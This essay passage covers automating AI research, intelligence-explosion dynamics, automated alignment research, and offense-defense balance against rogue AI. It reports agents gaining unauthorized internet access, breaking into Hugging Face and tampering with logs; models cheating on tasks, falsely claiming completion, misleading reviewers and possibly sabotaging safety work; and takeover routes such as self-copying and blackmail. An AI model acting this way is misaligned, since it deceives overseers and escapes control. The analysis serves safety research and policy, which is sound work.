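Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same chips and let those chips run more copies of it. If the AI can do research, the copies find better algorithms, and the cycle repeats. A company can start using improved software internally almost immediately, but better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at this research, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

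Whether the cycle accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research effort. A standard equation from the economics of innovation, which Ord applies to AI, is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β is positive if each discovery makes the next one harder. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies the chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists call λ/β the return to research effort, r, so the threshold is r = 1.

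A modest difference on either side of that line has large effects. Suppose efficiency doubles ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold, and the first doubling takes eight months, the doubling time Ho and colleagues found for language models.

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|
| A quarter less time than the one before | 2.5 years |
| The same time as the one before | 6.7 years |
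| A quarter more time than the one before | 22 years |

A compute cap with a thousandfold safety margin would stop working after each of these periods.

In the first row, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 32 months. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord shows that it would require the time for one trip around the loop (the "generation time") to shrink toward zero. If no doubling could take less than three months, the ten doublings in the first row would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so a process can run out of human control without a mathematical "singularity".

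A regulator can also set a minimum generation time, as the waiting period that Amodei proposed would do. A three-month wait would reduce the pace by a third if a model takes six months to build, and by three quarters if automation cuts that to one month. The rule therefore slows progress by a larger fraction as development speeds up, provided that inspectors can tell when a company is using a new model in its research.

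### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited historical data, and several other factors could slow progress.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues think the available data would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and nobody knows how much further better methods could extend this. Training data may also run short, because the supply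 of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. AI can produce its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less easily in biology.

Work that AI can't do also limits how fast research can speed up. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and people did the remaining 10% as slowly as before, progress would be only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to cause growth spurts. For example, AI might quickly improve the low-level programs that run on chips, but if these are already half as efficient as they can be, it can at most double their speed. An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI getting much better at programming and mathematics but not at less tidy work. Even so, an AI that is superhuman at programming could be dangerous long before it could run a company.

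In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Politics may slow AI more than technical limits do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

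METR's "time horizon", the best-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. By then METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models, and it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Since then it has been hard to tell from time horizons whether progress has sped up.

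The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so it isn't capped by a single longest task. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than before 2024, but the rate has been steady, and a strong feedback loop should have made it speed up.

Inside the laboratories, automation has moved much faster than the index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people at the company wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Even if the figures are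 accurate and that 26% now takes no time, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster unless AI also sped up the rest. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out from such figures whether the loop already sustains itself. Under their condition, the loop accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in capabilities from better algorithms, which is about 6.5 points on Epoch's index when efficiency is multiplied by 2.7. The third is the proportional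 increase in research effort from each point on the index, which has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to accelerate.

They estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable boost at that starting point. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. At 15% a point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

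This result is less certain than the gap suggests. If the return to research is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8% and the loop would already sustain itself. The average may also hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it was 19% a point, above even the higher threshold. Other errors would make the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineering also doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Overall, the loop probably did not sustain itself in mid-2026, but it seems to have been getting stronger and might cross the threshold without anyone outside the companies noticing.

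Forecasts vary accordingly. In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and professional-level forecasters gave 8%. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

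### A law that takes two years

Suppose a legislature begins work on a law when AI can complete tasks that take a person one working day, and the law takes effect two years later. If the length of those tasks doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, so AI can do about two weeks of work when the law takes effect. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2^6, or 64, and AI can do about three months of work. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, the factor is nearly 300.

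A well-written law need not depend on what AI can do at any one time, but lawmakers who write detailed rules for current systems will end up regulating systems that companies no longer use. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. If a regulator already had the power to act and needed only 30 days, the length of task AI can complete would grow by about 19% in that time, even if it doubled every four months, and longer tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger. The MIRI draft treaty gives its technical body such a power. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow and having the option to shut down risky experiments.

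Such powers are useful only if regulators know when to use them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges the available evidence too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the laboratories spend on running AI for research, although their calculation depends heavily on that figure.

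### Whether a slow takeoff would give warning

A slow takeoff gives people more time, but they may not know it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. A government that followed only economic statistics would have seen almost no effect from AI while it was taking over a quarter of the research at Anthropic.

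Companies may also keep their strongest systems to themselves. Of the 25 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The public would then see progress as a series of large jumps between releases. Ord adds that larger jumps remove the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power, which is supposedly the main advantage of a slow takeoff.

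The summer of 2026 brought a clear warning, far more concrete than the thought experiments that earlier arguments relied on. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from each other. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

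Companies and governments could reverse the training pauses, the White House accord and the incident channel that followed. Four months after the break-in, the United States still had no new law that could stop a training run. At the faster rate in the example, the length of task that AI could complete would have doubled in that time.

Political attitudes can also change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give political barriers more weight because the Trump administration reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model despite its earlier hands-off approach. A more frightening incident might produce a binding law within weeks, especially if officials had a draft ready. But the incident would have to persuade officials without being too severe to survive, and a slow takeoff does not ensure that such an incident comes first.

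## Using AI to speed up safety research

If AI can do AI research, some of that research can be about safety. A company that runs millions of copies of a model to find better training methods could also have them look for ways to test and correct its systems. Researchers would then finish their safety work sooner, so a halt or slowdown would not have to last as long. Martin's combined strategy relies partly on using AI in this way.

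### Two feedback loops

In two 2025 essays, Carlsmith describes a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI speeds up its own development. In the safety loop, people do safety research with AI systems they can already use safely. The results let them safely build stronger systems, which do more and better safety research.

Developers risk losing control when they build AI that is more capable than they know how to make safe. The safety loop can prevent this by outpacing the capability loop, so that developers always know how to make their next system safe. It can also help restrain the capability loop, for example by giving governments better forecasts of the danger.

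Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important part of the safety loop. His milestone is an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. With such a system, people could run many fast copies on the rest of the problem. No single result would have to save the world, and Carlsmith suggests calling the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts."

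A commenter on the essay objected that each developer has its own level of capability and its own ability to handle it, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith had acknowledged this complication but left it out for simplicity. Because of it, the safety loop does not remove Barten's worry about careless developers, who can ignore any safety methods that others publish.

### When safety research speeds up less

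AI may not help both loops equally. Suppose AI does a share f of some work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. A job that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so the work as a whole goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table assumes that AI can do 80% of safety work and 95% of capability work.

| AI's speed at the work it can do | Safety work speeds up | Capability work speeds up | Slowdown needed to keep step |
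|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 1.5-fold |
| 50 times human speed | 4.6 times | 14.5 times | 3.1-fold |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 20 times | 4-fold |

If AI works at 50 times human speed, regulators would have to slow capability work about threefold for safety work to keep up. Faster AI widens the gap, because the work people still do takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

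The two shares are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. They matter more than the AI's speed. If AI could do 90% of safety work at 50 times human speed, safety work as a whole would go 8.5 times faster, and capability work would need only a 1.7-fold slowdown. If AI could do only 80%, even infinitely fast AI could make safety work at most five times faster.

Carlsmith also worries that AI will learn to do capability research long before it can do safety research. Suppose capability research becomes 14.5 times faster one year before safety research speeds up at all. Suppose also that each year's worth of capability research at the old pace requires a year's worth of safety research. After that first year, safety research would be 13.5 years of work behind. Even at 4.6 times the old pace, it would take almost three years to catch up, and capability research would have to stop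 completely during that time.

A threefold slowdown is more modest than a ban. Amodei's proposed waiting period might achieve it once automation had cut the time to build a model to a month.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the stage of AI development when AI is capable enough to improve safety work radically, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken, the "sweet spot". Since the definition includes the precautions, people can widen the sweet spot by improving their security and monitoring, partly with help from AI.

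If governments can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, there is a good argument for using it once AI systems can do much of the safety research but before they could take over if they chose to. During an earlier pause, people would have to do most of that research themselves.

In the earlier example, safety research halved a 20% risk every five years and the best halt lasted about 24 years. If AI made the research 4.6 times faster, the risk would halve every 13 months, and the best halt would last about seven and a half years and leave a risk of less than 0.2%. If we also count each person's own risk of dying, the faster research would shorten the best halt from about nine years to a little over four. These shorter halts are much more plausible than one of 24 years.

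The calculation leaves out two difficulties. A halt on stronger AI would also keep safety researchers from getting stronger AI to help them, so their work may slow down once existing systems have done what they can. AI that can speed up safety research can probably speed up capability research too. A cap on training would leave these systems running, so inspectors would also have to check how people use finished models.

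Carlsmith doubts that governments should save their restraint for the sweet spot. Restraint used early may not leave less for later, because early efforts give governments practice, build the necessary institutions and make stricter policies politically possible. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race to the edge of danger and slow down only at the last moment, since racing creates momentum. Chips that report on their own use take years to develop, which supports his doubt, since a government that waits for the sweet spot before starting may not have them in time.

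There may also be no sweet spot. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak to perform a pivotal act implies something close to this. Or the sweet spot may exist, but developers may pass through it too quickly. Suppose it covers a tenfold range of effective compute. At the recent growth rate of about 12-fold a year, developers would cross that range in 11 months, or in about five weeks if automation made progress ten times faster.

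### What automated researchers have done so far

The best results come from problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model at Anthropic, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

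Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, on ten known failures, including deception, leaking private information and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the model to a separate program that scored it on three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model. The scoring program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

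According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is uneven because the researchers never learned how their ideas scored, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it is partly luck. The study shows that agents can search through many methods quickly, but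 not that they have better ideas than experts.

The researchers' ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. So AI may be able to do nearly all the work on failures that people can already measure, once somebody has chosen the tests.

In a test closer to Carlsmith's safety loop, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Chen and colleagues measured only those ten failures, using the same auditing tool that had guided Sonnet's search, so the model could still fail in ways nobody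 thought to test.

Agents did much worse without a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

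The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, but the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for running the model.

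Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. But Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well for Chen and colleagues, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

People may therefore remain the slow part of the process wherever someone has to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from finding and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create such evaluations and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas. Other researchers are automating more of the cycle around a fixed test. The system in *ReSI* (2026) develops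 safety training for a model's particular weaknesses and checks each update against fixed criteria before accepting it. Fixed criteria keep the standard from slipping, but nothing pushes the system to repair a weakness that they don't cover.

### Results that people cannot check

Carlsmith expects automation to work best where people can tell good research from bad. Some alignment research produces results that can be scored, and much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where people can settle a disagreement by running another experiment. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as judging whether an untested plan for controlling superintelligence makes sense. People can only think and argue about such questions, and they have a poor record of settling questions this way.

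*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could lead people to release a dangerous system even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to combine the research into one estimate of whether the next system is safe. Nobody can test this directly, because a real test would mean giving the system a chance to cause serious harm. Agents that learn from human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be those they miss. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

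Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that share an unnoticed assumption. To put numbers on this, suppose a new system initially seems as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, even a dangerous system would have produced the same reassuring results. The chance that the system is dangerous is then about 9%, even if every paper reported its experiment correctly.

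AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task 29% of the time. People can catch such behavior fairly easily in programming, but would find it much harder to catch in a long argument about the safety of a new kind of AI.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. AI agents could run thousands of experiments on breaking hard judgments into easier ones, having AI systems criticize each other's claims, and reading what happens inside a model. The first automated researchers need only match top human experts, so people would not have to judge superhuman work at the start. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or plan products also have to check work that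 has no simple score, so they will pay for solutions.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the known methods will be enough. Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones would still leave some that are hard, and nobody has a good way to recombine them when their errors are correlated. Physicists eventually abandoned the ether, the substance they thought carried light waves, because experiments kept contradicting it. But if researchers misjudge an AI that can take over, they may have no time to correct the mistake.

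Carlsmith's answer is convincing for finding and repairing particular failures, but much less convincing for making the final judgment about safety. Regulators need that judgment to decide when a halt can end, so automated research can shorten a halt only if they have good reason to trust it.

### Deliberate underperformance and sabotage

A misaligned system might hold back its best work or introduce errors on purpose. It might do this only in safety research, to make that research fail, while helping normally with capability research. Capability research would then get further ahead of safety research while the developer believed that both were making progress.

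In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were secretly pursuing power, and he hoped that the first systems able to automate research would be similar to them. Developers could also give research tasks to systems with no long-term goals, or use methods for detecting hidden goals. As a last resort, they could use work from systems they distrust, but only work they can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until the research made it possible to rule out hidden goals.

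In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch* suggest that current agents are not good enough at locating this kind of cheating.

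Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their logs, and their agents willingly dropped attractive claims that the agents' own experiments had refuted. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with records of their actions. This doesn't prove that the agents had a long-term plan to gain power, but developers can no longer assume that agents will leave accurate records of what they did.

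### Too little time or money

Carlsmith admits that he has no clever reply to the worry that developers will spend too little on safety or run out of time. He thinks they have to do the work and somebody has to give them the time to do it.

The cost of the AI need not be an obstacle. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to a human researcher. The time experiments take may be a tighter limit. Their agents could try 150 methods because each training run took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days. If each method needed a three-day test and five agents each ran one test at a time, the search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues expect safety to improve more slowly than capability because developers can usually measure capability sooner.

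Companies also choose how to divide their AI labor between product work and safety research, and better products bring in money sooner than safer ones. If regulation required a company to meet a safety standard before training its next model, the company would have a commercial reason to move agents to safety research. But the rule would also reward companies for finding easy ways to pass, so its value would depend on how well its tests measure safety.

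### Whether people have to become smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment, with or without AI's help. Carlsmith reports that, as of early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. He also quotes Leahy and colleagues, who object that people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on AI to solve alignment.

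A clear advantage of enhanced people over AI is that they would probably keep human values without anyone having to work out how to instill them. They might also be able to judge arguments that today's researchers can't follow.

Yudkowsky warns that alignment research would make an AI think about human psychology and AI code. Carlsmith replies that today's models have already learned about such subjects from the internet, so the research adds less danger than it seems to. He supports careful work on human enhancement, including with help from AI, but expects it to require a longer halt than governments are likely to sustain. He thinks refusing AI's help now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available before anyone had seriously tried it. He adds that if MIRI's leaders are right that people can't solve alignment this way, automated research could produce evidence of that and help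 persuade governments to accept a long halt. That would require the research to fail visibly, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that it will appear to succeed.

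## Whether defense can keep up with attack

A permanent ban would be unnecessary if people could withstand a hostile AI built by someone else. Aligned AI might provide that protection by repairing software, detecting new diseases and guarding power plants. This is the third way out that Barten described in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. He doubted it would work, but he did not compare particular weapons with the defenses against them.

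### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is, roughly, how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars over territory. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defenses worth $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage.

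People also use the term for other measures, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These can give different results, since a cyberattack may be cheap and easy but do little harm. For a takeover, the most important measure is whether an attack can succeed completely even once, because people could not recover and try again.

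The same paper notes that defense has usually had the advantage in war. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin write that offense has often won, because defenders must protect many points and an attacker needs only one. Both can be right about different kinds of conflict, since an army that breaks through at one point still has to win the war, while a single flaw may give a hacker everything they want.

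*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that the balance also depends on how much both sides invest. It describes a conflict by a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. If both sides double their investment, the ratio of A to D stays the same, but F may rise or fall.

### Why investment can help attackers first and defenders later

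Suppose a country builds a wall along half of its border. Invaders go around it, so the wall is nearly useless. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as effective. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but not along the Belgian border, probably in part to save money, and Germany went around the line in 1940.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. In their model, a program has N flaws and each side finds some of them at random. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

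A × (1 − D/N),

where A and D are the numbers of flaws that the attacker and the defender find. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. But defenders have to find nearly all the flaws before they are safe. When each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker has as many usable ones as when each side finds 10.

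The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws. In practice they do, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools and so find mostly the same flaws, defenders do better than the table shows.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result holds only if defenders invest. Many organizations run old software and spend little on security. If such an organization finds none of the flaws in its software, an attacker can use every flaw they find, however good the best defensive tools are.

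Some conflicts may never reach the stage where further investment helps the defender. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, a conflict will reach it if a full defense works at each point, the defender can cover every point, and an attacker who is stopped everywhere gains nothing, though other conflicts may reach it too. They doubt that a defender can cover every point against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if a ship filled the sky with them. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, 10 interceptors let through 2 of 10 missiles on average, and 100 interceptors let through 20 of 100, so more missiles get through when both sides invest more at the same ratio. Swarms of drones may be easier to stop, because defensive drones can hover in place and fight several attackers in turn.

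### The argument from a lead in resources

Defenders could keep up by having far more resources than attackers. The commenter who told Barten that aligned AI could gain an insurmountable lead said the AI would push technology as far as it could go and build industry from unclaimed resources in space. In the commenter's view, physical barriers, detectors and sterilization would then block biological weapons completely. A very rich defender would probably find any software flaw that a poor attacker could, and millions of drones and interceptors could meet each nuclear attack. If physics allowed a weapon that let a small group destroy a much larger civilization, the larger civilization would discover it first and could enforce a ban.

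The models support part of this argument. If a defender finds 99 of a program's 100 flaws, an attacker who can find only one has a 1% chance of finding the flaw the defender missed. If a defender fires ten interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of success, about one missile in ten million will get through. A defender with enough resources can therefore succeed even when offense has the advantage.

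The size of the lead depends on how early the defender starts and how fast resources grow. Suppose both sides double their resources every T years from the same starting point, and the attacker starts L years later. The defender then has 2^(L/T) times as much. If stopping an attack costs c times as much as making it, the defender needs a head start of at least

L = T × log₂ c years.

If resources double every year and defense takes 100 times as many resources as attack, the defender needs a head start of 6.6 years. A head start of four months would give the defender only 26% more resources than the attacker. If resources doubled every month, four months would give the defender 16 times as much. The argument therefore holds only if the defender has a long head start, resources grow extremely fast, or the defender begins with much more than the attacker.

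Barten also doubted that the lead would exist when people first needed it, because an AI might become able to take over the world before any AI could build a large industry in space. The commenter pointed out that growth fast enough to provide this protection could also let one country safely disarm its rivals. The rivals would have to expand just as fast or make a deal that they could verify or trust, and all their options would look frightening. The lead might end the danger from later rogue systems, but countries would first have to get through the period when one of them was building it.

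### What a rogue system can do that a defender may not

Even a stronger defender might lose if its owners did not let it act. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that people may not trust a good AGI enough to use it fully, that defenders may lack resources, and that attack may be easier than defense. In some cases, defenders would have to prevent the bad AGI from existing. Byrnes does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

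Byrnes thinks the only feasible solutions may be extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, hand over their defense to a friendly AGI that they could no longer correct, or build enormous defenses after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely. Only the first, a ban, requires no AGI, so his argument leads to the same option as Barten's.

Legal limits put defenders at a further disadvantage. Barten and Martin point out that a rogue AI can copy itself onto any server it hacks, hire people with stolen money and blackmail officials. An aligned AI obeys its owners, who must obey the law. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but usually can't break into anyone else's. The police can act only after someone has broken a law, and only in their own country. An army can act abroad, but it may start a war. If an AI could gain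 power by legal persuasion alone, they might all lack the authority to stop it.

The attacking AI's owner may also be unwilling to stop it. Some people might want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, and others might refuse to believe that it could take over. Defenders then have to act against a person with legal rights as well as against the AI.

Defenders have some advantages too. They can raise money openly, cooperate with the authorities and ask the public for help. Governments could also give defensive AI more legal freedom, although a system with such powers would be dangerous too. Barten and Martin do not know which side's advantages are greater. Max Ra, commenting in a discussion of AGI safety, says a rogue AI has another advantage because it does not have to coordinate people who want different things.

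A hostile AI also gains from choosing when to attack. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people control obedient, self-improving AGIs. In that world, whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AGI quickly becomes more intelligent and better armed. A single cruel owner could do this even if every AGI were perfectly obedient. The argument depends on how easy it is to hide. If governments register large chip clusters and inspect how they are used, as in the MIRI draft treaty, a secret build-up becomes harder and defenders have more time to notice it.

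### Layers and routes

Barten and Martin recommend many imperfect layers of defense, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. They illustrate this with an invented logistics AI that has a hidden flaw but passes its safety tests. After its release, it secretly copies itself and breaks into the control systems of warehouses. Security software detects the unusual traffic and a separate monitor detects the extra computing, and people isolate the AI before it can go further.

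If four layers of defense each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are independent, an attack has a 0.2⁴ = 0.16% chance of getting past all of them. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about an 80% chance of getting through at least once.

Layers of defense also block only the routes they cover. Barten and Martin warn that if an AI can take over through any one field, such as biological weapons, it doesn't matter how well people defend the others. A commenter under *Six thoughts on AI safety* lists possible routes, including nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, nanobots and mirror bacteria, which are made from mirror images of life's usual molecules. In a world with misaligned superintelligences, aligned AI would need a technical defense against every such technology and enough time to build it.

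Suppose attackers have five separate routes and defenders have a 95% chance of holding each one. The chance of holding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If defenders had to hold them again every decade, their chance of lasting five decades would be about 28%.

Shared weaknesses change both results. Suppose each layer still misses 20% of attacks, but a quarter of those misses, or 5% of all attacks, exploit a flaw that all four layers share. Suppose also that each route still fails 5% of the time, but that most of these failures come from a single event that has a 4% chance of happening and breaks all five routes.

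| | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get past four layers | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| Chance that all five routes hold | 77% | 91% |

The shared flaw lets through more than 30 times as many attacks. Across the routes, shared failures make it more likely that nothing goes wrong, because the failures tend to happen together. But when something does go wrong, every defense may fail at once, leaving no fallback. Running all the defenses on copies of one AI model would create this kind of shared weakness, so it is safer to use different models and include some defenses that need no AI.

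### Building the defenses first

People can start on many of these defenses before anyone has an aligned superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a program based on this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, but also for decentralized and democratic. People would speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone power over others, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Examples include secure software, better vaccines, clean indoor air, and ways to check whether information is true.

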